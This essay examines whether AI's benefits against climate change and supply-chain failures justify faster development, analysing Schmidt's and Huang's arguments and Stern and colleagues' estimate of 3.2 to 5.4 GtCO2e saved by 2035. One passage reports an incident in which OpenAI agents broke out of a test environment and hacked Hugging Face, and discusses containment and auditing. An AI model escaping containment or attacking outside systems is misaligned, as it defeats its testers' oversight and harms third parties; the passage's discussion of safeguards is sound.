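# Do AI's benefits for climate change and supply chains justify faster development despite accidents and misuse?

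## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which normally take human intelligence, such as translating a text or predicting tomorrow's wind. Engineers already use it against climate change, for example to run industrial equipment on less energy, and companies use it to plan the movement of goods. Some technology executives, investors and researchers argue that AI is so useful against large crises such as climate change that companies should develop it faster, or at least that governments should not slow them down. Others reply that more powerful systems also cause worse accidents and give more help to people who want to do harm.

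Whether the first group is right depends on several separate claims, and it is easy to accept one of them and suppose that the rest come with it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Climate change and failures in supply chains (the suppliers, factories and carriers that bring goods to buyers) are grave, and they feed each other.
2. AI can reduce the harm from them substantially.
3. That reduction depends on more capable AI, and on having it sooner.
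4. What the world gains from the extra speed exceeds what it loses through additional accidents and misuse.

Therefore AI development should go faster.

Research supports the idea that crises can feed each other. In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, a report from two environmental research institutes and the AI company Google DeepMind, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) describe how floods, fires, conflicts and epidemics have increasingly struck the same country within the same year, especially between 1970 and 2000. Trade spreads such shocks between countries. For example, a sudden ban on fertiliser exports in one country can shrink the harvest in another. They note that most risk management still plans for one shock in one sector. This makes an effective remedy more important, but it doesn't show whether AI is one.

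### How people count the benefit

Premise 2, that AI can reduce the harm substantially, is a claim about quantity. For climate change, the usual unit is the GtCO2e, the amount of greenhouse gases that has the same warming effect as a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This unit lets researchers add up gases of very different strength. A tonne of methane, for instance, warms the planet over a century about as much as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Argus Media reports that, in the EU's emissions database, carbon dioxide made up 73.8% of the world's 2025 emissions and methane 17.6%.

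The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates world emissions for 2025 at 58.4 GtCO2e, as Carbon Brief reported in *UNEP* (2026), so one GtCO2e is a little under 2% of a year's emissions. The estimate is about 0.16 GtCO2e lower than the one for 2024, but it is uncertain, and UNEP declined to conclude that emissions had fallen. An AI application that saved 0.1 GtCO2e a year would be worth having, but the saving would be too small to detect in the world total. Researchers have to estimate it by studying the aircraft or buildings where the application runs.

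A more demanding yardstick is the gap between what governments have pledged and what their climate goals require. According to the UNEP text that the website Desdemona Despair reposted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), even if countries met all their pledges, including those that depend on outside help, their emissions in 2035 would be 6 GtCO2e above a path that keeps warming below 2°C. They would be 16 GtCO2e above the lowest path that brings warming back to 1.5°C by 2100.

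Figures for what AI could save are often potential estimates, which assume that people widely adopt a technology. A forecast instead estimates what will happen. Suppose heating the world's offices emits 1 GtCO2e a year, and some software could cut that by a tenth. The potential saving is 0.1 GtCO2e a year. If a third of the offices install the software and half of those later switch it off, the forecast saving is less than 0.02 GtCO2e a year.

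The shortfall may have little to do with how good the AI is. *We need to use AI to fight climate change*, an undated essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a survey of more than 1,000 leaders of AI or climate projects. Of these, 78% named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, and 67% said their organisation lacked confidence in AI data and analysis.

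A saving must also be measured against a scenario, usually business as usual, in which present policies and trends continue. UNEP expects current policies to lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to the text on Desdemona Despair. The choice of scenario can make a saving look larger or smaller. Software that saves electricity cuts emissions a lot if coal plants supply the grid, but rather little once solar and wind have replaced them. So far, solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

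Any estimate of AI's benefit also has to subtract the harm from the electricity and hardware it uses. Galaz and colleagues call the long-run balance contested. Some analysts expect a net benefit for the climate, provided that investment and climate policy steer AI towards it. Others expect efficiency gains to encourage so much extra consumption that the harm grows.

Supply chains have no common unit like the GtCO2e. Companies count days of delay, missing parts or money, so the two halves of premise 2 are hard to add together.

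### Frontier AI and specialised tools

The claim that the reduction depends on more capable AI is about frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The term covers the leading models at a given time and, by extension, the work of building stronger ones. One example is the newest model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which the same person may use to draft a letter to a landlord and repair a spreadsheet.

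A specialised tool is an AI system built for one task. Bengio and colleagues use the term "narrow AI" for much the same thing. Examples include programs that rank web search results, forecast the weather or route aircraft.

The line between specialised and general AI is blurry. Microsoft's Aurora, a model trained on more than a million hours of data about the Earth's physical systems, can predict air quality, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Aurora handles more than one task, but it cannot write a letter or a computer virus, so it makes sense to count it as a specialised tool when weighing benefits against risks.

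If specialised tools could deliver the whole reduction, premise 2 would be true, because AI would reduce the harm substantially, but premise 3 would be false, because nobody would need a stronger general-purpose model to get the benefit. This case is plausible. Galaz and colleagues sorted 5,603 papers on AI in sustainability research, from 2020 to 2024, by the generation of AI the researchers had used. Of these, 2,381 used classical machine learning, meaning statistical methods that mostly predate 2010 and run on ordinary processors. Another 2,163 used deep learning (large artificial neural networks) for some narrow purpose, such as mapping coral reefs from aerial images. Only 1,059, or 19%, used the newer generation, which includes image generators, robotics and the language models behind chatbots. The team adds that the older approach is often the best choice and that anything more sophisticated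 would be "methodological overkill".

The count measures what researchers published, which may be a poor guide to what cuts emissions. A language model sorted the papers using only their abstracts, though it agreed with human checkers on the method for 88 of 100 sampled papers. The count stops in 2024, before the strongest recent models existed. Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models, partly funded the study and employs two of the co-authors, but that interest would be unlikely to lead the team to play down advanced AI.

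The energy analyst Ketan Joshi reached a similar view from the opposite side. For a group of environmental organisations, he examined 154 claims that AI will benefit the climate on balance. Joshi writes in *NEW REPORT* that most of the supposed benefit comes from older, smaller forms of machine learning. The organisations' press release, Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), says he found no case in which a consumer chatbot had produced a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. It also accuses companies of blurring the difference between these two kinds of AI. The organisations are campaign groups, and a claim without published evidence may still turn out to be true. Their complaint about blurring is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the step from "AI helps" to "stronger AI is necessary".

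Premise 3 could still be true. A stronger general-purpose model might design better specialised tools, and do it faster than people can. Galaz and colleagues themselves imagine a project in which a language model helps write the code that connects sensors, simulations and decisions. A model that takes instructions in ordinary language might also partly make up for the lack of expertise that many leaders cited in the survey.

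How much stronger models would help depends mainly on what now limits the specialised tools. They should help a good deal if the shortage is of ideas and code, but less if it is of measurements from poor countries or of utilities willing to buy the tools. Galaz and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They do not expect growing investment in AI generally to produce breakthroughs in sustainability research fast enough, and they point to a lack of technical expertise, poor access to computing power and too little collaboration between AI developers and environmental scientists.

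### Accidents, misuse and the price of speed

Premise 4 is about accidents and misuse, the harms to be weighed against the benefits. An accident is harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as when someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take and it gives a dangerous dose. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails that appear to come from a bank.

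*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a separate category, misalignment, for systems that pursue goals at odds with what people wanted. Under the broader definition, these systems also cause accidents, since nobody intended the harm. Bengio and colleagues add systemic risks, such as job losses. Premise 4 leaves these out because they are neither accidents nor misuse.

Faster development would add to the danger both because systems become more capable and because of the pace itself. Grey and Segerie hold that more capable systems create risks on a larger scale, because the abilities that make a system useful also make its failure or abuse worse. For example, a model that writes working code can also help write malware, software that damages computers or breaks into them. Bengio and colleagues warn that rapid development can push companies to put speed before risk management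 and leaves institutions less time to learn how to govern the technology. On that view, the same model could be more dangerous if it were released two years earlier.

Specialised tools can also fail. A flood model trained mostly on data from rich, well-monitored countries may miss a flood in a poor one. That risk comes from relying on the flood model, and training a stronger chatbot does not increase it.

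The comparison in premise 4 is between what speed adds on each side. It is not between all the good and all the harm that AI will ever do. Suppose a stronger model would make possible a saving of 0.5 GtCO2e a year, and faster development would bring that saving forward by two years. Speed is then worth 1 GtCO2e. The saving may go on for decades, but the later years would have come anyway. In symbols, faster development pays if

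s × t × v > Δp × H

where s is the yearly saving that only stronger AI can deliver, t the number of years by which speed brings it forward, and v the value of avoiding one GtCO2e. On the right, Δp is the increase in the probability of a catastrophe that comes with the speed, and H is the size of that catastrophe, in the same unit of value.

This is crude. It includes only one catastrophe, though there are many possible harms, and it leaves out supply chains. It also treats every tonne alike, although a tonne avoided early may matter more if it helps prevent the irreversible loss of an ice sheet. But it does show that if specialised tools can deliver the whole reduction, s is zero and so is the left side, however severe the climate crisis is.

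### Three conclusions

People who agree that the world needs AI to fight climate change may want quite different policies. One is wider adoption ("use AI more"). A government could pursue this by opening its weather and energy data to researchers and by training staff, without waiting for a new frontier model. The case for wider adoption rests on premises 1 and 2, and on a check that each application does more good than harm.

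"Do not constrain AI" is a conclusion about rules. Its defenders also have to show that the rules in question would block useful applications and would prevent too little harm to justify that loss. "Build stronger AI sooner" is about how much to invest in frontier AI and how fast to develop it, and its defenders need all four premises.

A person can consistently hold one of these views and reject another. *We need to use AI to fight climate change* urgently calls for more use of AI, but it also calls on businesses, investors and regulators to set up guardrails, and it warns against treating climate change as an engineering problem for AI to fix. Someone else might want stronger models soon and strict rules for their use. The effect of a rule also depends on what it restricts. A limit on training frontier models would leave an existing flood-warning system running, while a ban on automated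 control of power grids would stop a climate application without slowing the development of frontier models.

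## Eric Schmidt in 2024 and Jensen Huang in 2026: how advocates state the case

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave a much-quoted version of the argument at a summit on AI and energy in October 2024. An interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's energy demand and still keep pace with its climate goals. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, Schmidt answered that the world would miss the goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it". He granted that AI's energy needs would be a problem but said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

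Schmidt had just listed ways to save power, such as better battery materials and smaller losses in power lines, and predicted that AI's power needs would far exceed the savings. He expected firms to become more efficient, because they dislike large power bills, but he was sure that conservation would not be enough. He also acknowledged that people might make mistakes in how they use AI.

His reasoning seems to run like this:

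1. The world will miss its climate goals whether or not anyone constrains AI, because it is badly organised.
2. Constraining AI would therefore leave the climate problem in place.
3. Unconstrained AI might solve it.

Schmidt therefore concludes that it is better not to constrain AI. This is the conclusion about rules from the three set out earlier. He did not say in this exchange that companies should build stronger models sooner.

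The argument relies heavily on the word "anyway." A government either meets a climate goal or misses it, but the damage from warming increases with temperature. If current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming, as UNEP expects, the world will miss 2°C by a wide margin, but it would still be much better off at 2.3°C. There is therefore still reason to limit emissions even if the world is certain to miss the goal.

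Schmidt also compares only two options, and there are others. In a February 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, Sherif Elsayed-Ali proposes that governments make the largest data-centre owners disclose their emissions and pay a targeted tax on them, and that they consider requiring new centres to include renewable power. Under these constraints a company could still train any model it liked, though higher costs might slow it down a little. Suppose the tax delayed by six months an invention that would save 0.2 GtCO2e a year. The delay would forgo 0.1 GtCO2e of savings. If the tax also cut data-centre emissions by 0.05 GtCO2e a year for four years, it would save 0.2 GtCO2e, twice the amount lost. Other numbers would favour Schmidt, but he would need to supply them for a particular rule.

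### Huang: more fossil fuel now, clean energy later

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI. The journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him for a *New York Times* podcast in September 2026, and Noah Gordon quotes his climate remarks in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026). Huang had no doubt that in four or five years the world would "use a lot more fossil fuel". But he thought the world had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, and he advised anyone who wants "to turn a corner on climate change" to "lean into AI".

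Some coverage made this sound more definite. The headline of *Jensen Huang dice que la IA salvará el clima* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, has Huang saying that AI will save the climate after causing enormous pain and suffering. In the English remarks that Jacobin quotes, he says the solution might be solar, nuclear or hydroelectric power, and he doesn't pick one.

Huang thinks AI's huge demand for energy could encourage new infrastructure and more sustainable sources, according to Multiplayer.it's *Jensen Huang*. In a Chinese account of the interview, 冷眸's *黄仁勋最新访谈* (2026), he also expects AI to speed up investment in sustainable energy over the long run.

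On this account, AI helps the climate by buying electricity. Data centres would do that even if AI models never improved, and so would any other rich industry with the same demand for electricity. This gives little support to premise 3, the claim that the benefit depends on more capable AI. Huang could reply that investors would not pay for the data centres unless they expected better models, which is probably true.

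New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) points out that renewable power built for data centres replaces none of the fossil fuel that the world already burns. Even if renewables met all of the new demand, emissions would stay where they were. Companies are also building gas plants for data centres, and those plants could run well beyond 2050. Huang's mechanism works only if orders from data centres make clean power cheaper for everybody else. That could happen with a young technology, because builders learn from each new plant, but orders for gas turbines don't make clean power cheaper.

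Huang comes close to drawing all three conclusions, though on different occasions. In June 2026 he called for wider use, telling the Associated Press, "I would advocate that everybody use AI" (Boak, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*). "Lean into AI" most naturally means the same. He prefers existing laws to new AI regulation (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*), although he told the Associated Press that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards. His plainest call for speed is in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (18 September 2026), where he wants development to go "as fast as we can". A listener has to combine the podcast with the television interview to get a climate case for faster development.

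### Huang's view of the risks

Huang can recommend speed because he regards AI's dangers as familiar engineering problems. Klein asked him about an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang saw two faults. The first was in containment, since testers need to isolate such agents properly, and the second was in alignment, by which he meant telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. His rule for companies was "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product."

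Klein objected that OpenAI had not shipped this system. According to 冷眸, Huang replied that the lab should find the cause, fix it and improve its procedures, but that if a lab said it had no way to contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". This goes much further than most industry executives would, and makes it hard to describe Huang as someone who wants no limits.

He compares an AI company to a carmaker, which can hold back a car it knows to be unsafe and is liable if it doesn't. The comparison works for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but less well for an agent that escapes during a test, because the agent harms outsiders before the company has a product to withhold. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it could pay, and the damages from a large enough catastrophe would exceed that.

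More than 1,300 employees of AI labs have signed a letter saying that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. When Klein raised this with Huang, Huang rejected it and said that nobody is pushing the labs to ship untested products. But he backed the letter's call for outside safety auditors. Without them, a lab would decide for itself whether it still had control, at the moment when it had the most to lose by stopping.

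Huang's advice on safety would also slow AI development. Dina reports him saying that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs and 20% into making them, whereas most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip. A lab that did this on a fixed budget would cut its capability work to a quarter of its present level, and it would need four times the budget to avoid that cut. Better testing might save some wasted effort, but Huang's recommendation to spend most of the effort on checking conflicts with his recommendation to go as fast as possible.

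Huang's statements over time show a similar tension. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that in the CBS interview Huang wanted AI companies to move at full speed, whatever others did. Some weeks earlier, he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina calls these statements opposites, but they could also be parts of one rule, that companies should go fast while they have control and stop when they lose it. The rule is coherent, but its safety depends on companies noticing in time that they have lost control.

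Huang told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 is 0%. If Δp in the inequality given earlier, the extra probability of catastrophe that comes with speed, were also zero, any climate benefit that depends on speed would be enough to justify it, however small. But Huang's remark doesn't show that Δp is zero. It leaves out catastrophes smaller than the end of the world, and it covers only about four years, while a model that companies build sooner might do its worst harm in 2033.

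Klein also raised the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10% chance of destroying society. Huang called it irresponsible and said it had no basis in science. He recalled that Hinton once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, which turned out to be bad advice. This is a fair reason to distrust Hinton's forecasts, but nobody has a scientific method that yields a forecast of zero. Hinton's 10% is an estimate of the whole danger, not of Δp, because some of that danger would remain if development went more slowly.

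### Other advocates

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, came closest to stating the whole argument. In 2023 he said, without qualification, that AI should go faster because it would help with dangers such as pandemics and climate change.

Other well-known statements are mostly predictions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" would make possible such triumphs as "fixing the climate", as quoted by Project Syndicate. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, placed his hopes in carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", according to Jacobin. Neither prediction is a policy recommendation, and one can believe that AI will fix the climate and still want it to arrive slowly. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI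 Slowdown* notes that by September 2026 both men had called for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in frontier capability. They seem to accept that AI's benefits will be huge but doubt premise 4, that the extra speed is worth the extra risk.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks society needs AI for the discoveries it could make. In January 2025 he wondered whether it might deliver the "perfect battery". This is a reason to build stronger AI, but he would need a further argument for hurrying. The investor Reid Hoffman claims more modestly that AI could help people working on fusion power, which supports using AI more widely.

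In Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), climate-technology investor Andrew Beebe argues that people in his field should embrace AI. He first notes that four technology companies expect to spend $745 billion on data-centre infrastructure in 2026, and that Google's emissions rose by more than 50% in five years, although it worked harder than its peers to find clean power. He weighs these downsides against Google's trial of a system for routing flights. His argument supports wider use of AI and tolerating the build-out. Someone worried about accidents and misuse could agree that AI is worth the money, electricity and carbon emissions that Beebe describes and still object to faster development.

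### Can invention repair a failure of organisation?

If the world is missing its goals because it is badly organised, as Schmidt says, it is unclear why a new invention should help. Elsayed-Ali makes this point, writing that many of the technologies needed for net-zero emissions already exist but conflicting political and economic interests hold up their use. Even if AI produced a working fusion reactor tomorrow, somebody would still have to finance it, find a site and connect it to the grid.

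Gordon turns this into a broader political objection, that the people building AI have neglected how technology works in a capitalist economy, where even a well-meaning AI company may be too afraid of its competitors to slow its research. On this view, technical progress may not change political relations quickly enough to prevent a climate catastrophe. The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* makes a similar argument, that the people who control investment decide which inventions mature, and choose with profit and geopolitical rivalry in mind. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) also blames existing social and economic systems.

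The best reply is that cheaper technology takes less organisation to adopt. Suppose clean steel costs $100 a tonne more than ordinary steel and avoids two tonnes of carbon dioxide. A steelmaker will switch only if a government charges at least $50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and voters may not accept that. If an invention cuts the extra cost to $20, a charge of $10 is enough. If clean steel becomes the cheaper kind, no charge is needed, because steelmakers will switch to increase their profits. Solar power has grown much faster than most forecasters expected, in large part because its cost fell, even though the world did not become much better organised. So Schmidt's inference can be repaired, because a badly organised world may still adopt clean technology if it is cheap.

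How far the repair goes depends on the invention. People will buy a better battery for its own sake, and lab-grown meat too if it tastes good and costs little, but carbon removal has no such buyers. Gordon notes that some climate models project it to grow a thousandfold in two or three decades, although nobody makes money from it. Even if AI cut the price by 90%, governments would still have to agree on who pays the rest. Ng has also suggested that AI could improve the science of cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The main difficulty there may be that spraying is cheap enough for one country to do alone, and other countries would have to live with the effects on their weather.

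Cheap new technology also has trouble displacing existing power plants. A solar farm has to cost less than a new gas plant to be built instead of one, but to replace an existing gas plant it has to cost less than that plant's fuel and upkeep alone, because the owner has already paid for construction. If the plant starts to become uncompetitive, its owner may lobby for subsidies. Every gas plant built in the next four or five years, when Huang expects fossil fuel use to rise, will increase the need for political action to close plants.

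Gordon proposes taking AI under public control, but the objection doesn't fully support that remedy. If political relations stop the world from using solar panels, a government that owned an AI company would be subject to the same relations, and a government that depends on coal revenue might use its AI to mine more coal. Huang told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of what government ownership would achieve.

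Gordon treats the other side fairly. He thinks it is unreasonable to demand a full explanation of a technology that nobody has invented yet, and he accepts that AI could bring astonishing breakthroughs well before mid-century.

### Whether promises weaken present effort

Some critics fear that the promise of AI does harm before anyone knows whether it will be fulfilled. If a government believes that a much cheaper solution will arrive in ten years, expensive emissions cuts today look wasteful, so it puts them off. If the solution doesn't arrive, the extra carbon dioxide emitted during the delay is already in the air.

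Gordon compares Huang to the economist William Nordhaus, who built an influential model of the climate and the economy that gave much less weight to future damage than to present costs. In 2013 Nordhaus simply assumed a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels. Gordon sees Huang as similarly confident that the future will be good without knowing how that will happen. Energy Humanities describes AI as commandeering climate action, and reports a group of researchers' warning that the excitement about AI hides who profits and who loses.

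Schmidt's remarks show how this could happen. He says first that conservation will not be enough, then that the world will miss its climate goals anyway, and finally that he is betting on AI. A listener who accepted all of this would have little reason to conserve energy at home.

It is harder to show that promises have this effect. Elsayed-Ali observes that Google and Microsoft often advertise their use of AI for sustainability, while Google's emissions have risen by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020. But he attributes the rise largely to data centres' demand for electricity, and that demand would have grown whatever the companies said about the climate. Establishing the effect would require a case where a government or a company did less because it expected AI to do more. Hope can also have the opposite effect, since voters may support a climate target more readily if they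 think engineers will soon make it affordable.

Even a well-founded expectation that AI will make emissions cuts cheaper is usually a poor reason to delay them. Suppose a country can spend $100 billion now to cut its emissions by 1 GtCO2e a year, and there is a 30% chance that AI will lower the cost to $20 billion in ten years. The expected cost after waiting is $76 billion, a saving of $24 billion, ignoring interest. But the country emits an extra 10 GtCO2e in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile only if each extra tonne does less than $2.40 of damage, and nearly all economists put the damage far higher. For cuts that are very expensive today, such as those in aviation, it may be reasonable to spend on research and wait. That affects which cuts to make first, but it doesn't justify doing less overall.

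### Who gains from the argument

Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who often criticises the AI industry, replied to Schmidt in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*. He says that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI and that we should take this conflict of interest seriously. Nearly everyone quoted here has a similar conflict. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips and had a market value of about $5 trillion in June 2026. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run AI labs, while Hoffman and Beebe are investors. Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, argued on a Heatmap podcast that AI is a net good for the climate, and he also discussed Nvidia's work with fossil fuel companies.

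A financial stake in AI doesn't make an argument for it wrong, and Schmidt could be right that the world is badly organised whatever shares he owns. People without a stake also see large benefits. Gordon cites a team led by the economist Nicholas Stern, which has no conflict of interest and expects AI to improve weather forecasts and make solar and wind power more efficient. Not everyone with a stake argues for what would profit them. Amodei and Altman, for example, support pacing. Huang's admission that fossil fuel use will rise is more believable because it is awkward for him. Critics have interests too, including Marcus, who wrote a book called *Taming Silicon Valley*.

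A speaker's financial stake matters more when he asks to be trusted. Schmidt said which way he would bet, but he did not estimate how likely AI is to solve the climate problem or how much worse the problem would be if AI failed. His bet is about as credible as his judgement, and it is reasonable to trust that judgement less when he makes money if others follow him. The same applies to Huang's 0%.

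Marcus adds that Schmidt conflates different kinds of AI, and he quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich on large language models (LLMs): "LLMs are not the AI we need to address climate change". Marcus would rather see money go to specialised tools. Part of his case is now out of date. He was writing before GPT-5, and he doubted that language models could help because they failed at simple river-crossing puzzles. Gordon, a critic of the industry, now accepts that AI beats people on some of the hardest tests. But Marcus's complaint about conflating kinds of AI doesn't depend on the puzzles, and Joshi's review of 154 claims supports it.

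Finally, Marcus wants independent scientists to estimate the odds and potential harms of Schmidt's bet, and society to have a vote on whether to take it. If the bet fails, most of the harm will fall on people who live near rising seas or depend on a single harvest, not on the investors who would gain if it succeeded. Society might well vote for the bet, but it could at least attach conditions, such as the tax on data-centre emissions that Elsayed-Ali proposes.

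## The Stern estimate: how much AI could cut emissions by 2035

Marcus wanted independent scientists to assess Schmidt's bet. The main academic attempt to measure the possible benefits of such a bet is *Green and intelligent*, published in June 2025. In it, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) calculated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year by 2035. Nicholas Stern and two of his co-authors work at the London School of Economics (LSE), and the other five work at Systemiq, an advisory firm. Stern and his colleagues estimate the potential saving but don't say how likely it is.

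The saving would equal 5% to 9% of the world's 2025 emissions. It would also close more than half of the 6 GtCO2e gap that UNEP projects for 2035 between emissions under countries' pledges and a path below 2°C. The comparison is rough but reasonable, because the team's baseline also assumes that governments meet their announced pledges. The team calls this baseline "business as usual", a term that more often means current policies. If governments miss their pledges, more coal plants will be running in 2035, and making better use of wind and solar power would save more than the team expects.

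Earlier estimates came from companies that sell AI. In 2019 the consultancy PwC and Microsoft estimated a possible saving of 1.5% to 4% of emissions by 2030, or 1 to 2.5 GtCO2e. In 2023 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Google estimated 5% to 10%, or 2.6 to 5.3 GtCO2e. These studies relied on surveys and on models that treat the whole economy as a set of linked markets. Stern and colleagues object that neither study was peer reviewed or disclosed its full method, and that such models are poorly suited to capturing society-wide changes. Published research is scarce in this debate. Of the 154 claims that Joshi reviewed, only 26% cited an academic paper and 36% cited no evidence at all, according to the Green Web Foundation, which helped commission his review.

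### How the model works

The team studied three sectors that together cause nearly half of the world's emissions: power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. AI could cut emissions in these sectors by persuading more people to adopt a low-carbon product, or by getting more out of the product once they have it. The model of adoption works as follows:

1. New products tend to spread along an S-curve. Sales grow slowly at first, then quickly in the mass market, and slowly again when only reluctant buyers are left. The team drew a curve for each sector from the history of similar technologies.
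2. They rated each product on affordability (its price compared with the alternatives), attractiveness (for example, its performance or taste) and accessibility (how easily people can get it and use it). Each rating has five levels, from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2).
3. They gave the three conditions fixed weights in each sector. More than one set of weights was consistent with the ratings for 2023, so they chose the set that favoured whichever condition experts thought most important. In power, this was affordability.
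4. Three conditions with five levels each make 125 combinations. The weights turn every combination into a "maturity score", and the S-curve turns the score into a market share.
5. They rated each product for 2035 twice, once under business as usual and once with AI. The difference in market share is AI's contribution, which they converted into emissions.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose affordability makes up 50% of the score, attractiveness 30% and accessibility 20%. A plant-based cheese is rather expensive (−1), tastes acceptable (0) and is easy to find (+1). Its score is

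m = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.3

Suppose also that the S-curve is A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(m − 1))), where A is the market share. The cheese then has 7% of the market. If AI finds a protein that improves the taste by one level, the score rises to 0 and the share to 12%. If AI also makes the cheese one level more affordable, the score rises to 0.5 and the share to 27%. The price cut adds three times as many buyers as the better taste, partly because affordability has more weight in the score and partly because the curve is steeper there.

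The team has to judge how far AI will raise each rating, and the model calculates the result from those judgments. The equations are therefore not evidence that AI will improve the taste of cheese or lower its price. Because the ratings have only five levels, a difference of one level can change the result a lot.

Anyone who estimates a technology's future effect must make some judgement of this kind, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the estimate. It helps that the team separates price, appeal and access, because a critic can then say which of them AI is unlikely to change. An S-curve also allows for sudden growth, as happened with solar power.

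### Adding up the parts

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Saving in 2035 (GtCO2e a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more electricity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes taste better and, in the higher scenario, cost no more | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | More shared trips, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

Alternative proteins, which are substitutes for meat and dairy, account for 3.0 of the 5.4 GtCO2e in the upper total and nearly all of the difference between the lower and upper totals.

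Under business as usual, the team expects alternative proteins to have 8% to 14% of the world's meat and dairy market in 2035. In an "ambitious" scenario, AI finds proteins with better taste and texture, and the share rises to 18% to 33%. In a "highly ambitious" scenario, AI also brings costs down to those of ordinary meat and dairy in every category, and the share reaches 27% to 50%. The total of 5.4 GtCO2e therefore requires alternative proteins to take half of the market.

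By the team's figures, each percentage point of that market saves about 0.09 GtCO2e a year. If AI added five points to the market share, the saving from food would be a little over 0.4 GtCO2e a year, and the total for all three sectors would be about 2.8 GtCO2e.

AlphaFold, a specialised tool from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, which should help researchers looking for a better substitute for cheese. But companies would then have to build the factories, and people would have to like the result. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), energy technologies such as air conditioning and solar panels took more than 30 years on average to get from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach the mass market. Food could spread faster, since people buy cheese every week and an air conditioner perhaps once in 15 years. Even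 so, half the market by 2035 seems very optimistic.

### Can AI get 20% more from wind and solar?

The 1.8 GtCO2e from power is the largest part of the lower total. Stern and colleagues expect AI to do little to increase the adoption of solar and wind power, which are already cheap and attractive. The reduction comes from a higher load factor, which is the electricity a plant delivers as a share of what it would deliver at full power all year. For example, an increase of a fifth would raise a wind farm's load factor from 30% to 36%.

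AI can reduce the amount of wind and solar power that is wasted. Grid operators sometimes order wind and solar farms to cut their output because the grid can't use or carry all of it, a practice called curtailment. Better forecasts from AI make curtailment less frequent. AI can also help owners schedule wind turbine repairs for calm days.

The size of the saving can be checked against an IEA estimate that reducing curtailment worldwide by one percentage point in 2035 would avoid about 0.12 GtCO2e. To save 1.8 GtCO2e in this way alone, AI would have to reduce curtailment by 15 points. A 20% rise in output would require a similar reduction, because a grid that wastes a sixth of its wind and solar power would deliver a fifth more if it wasted none. So the team seems to have applied nearly the full 20% worldwide, although they describe it as an upper limit ("up to 20%").

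Most grids waste much less than a sixth of their wind and solar power today. That waste tends to grow as countries build more wind and solar, so there will be more for AI to save in 2035. But a large part of the 20% would still have to come from the turbines and panels generating more.

Stern and colleagues also cite another 20% figure that often appears in this debate. DeepMind found that its forecasts could raise the value of wind energy by about that much. The IEA makes clear that this is financial value. A wind farm operator who can commit to output in advance may earn more from the same electricity, so the result is weak evidence of how much extra electricity AI can provide.

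For cars, the team expects cuts of 0.4 GtCO2e from shared trips and 0.2 from faster adoption of electric vehicles. The IEA is less sure that emissions would fall, because self-driving cars could become cheap and convenient enough to draw people away from public transport. Software that fills empty car seats saves fuel only if the passengers would otherwise have driven rather than taken the train.

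Even the lower total of 3.2 GtCO2e assumes that AI succeeds in all three sectors, so it isn't a pessimistic case. But the estimate excludes emissions cuts from factories, buildings and aviation, and from better climate policy and investment, so it may understate AI's benefit, as the team acknowledges.

### What the estimate leaves out

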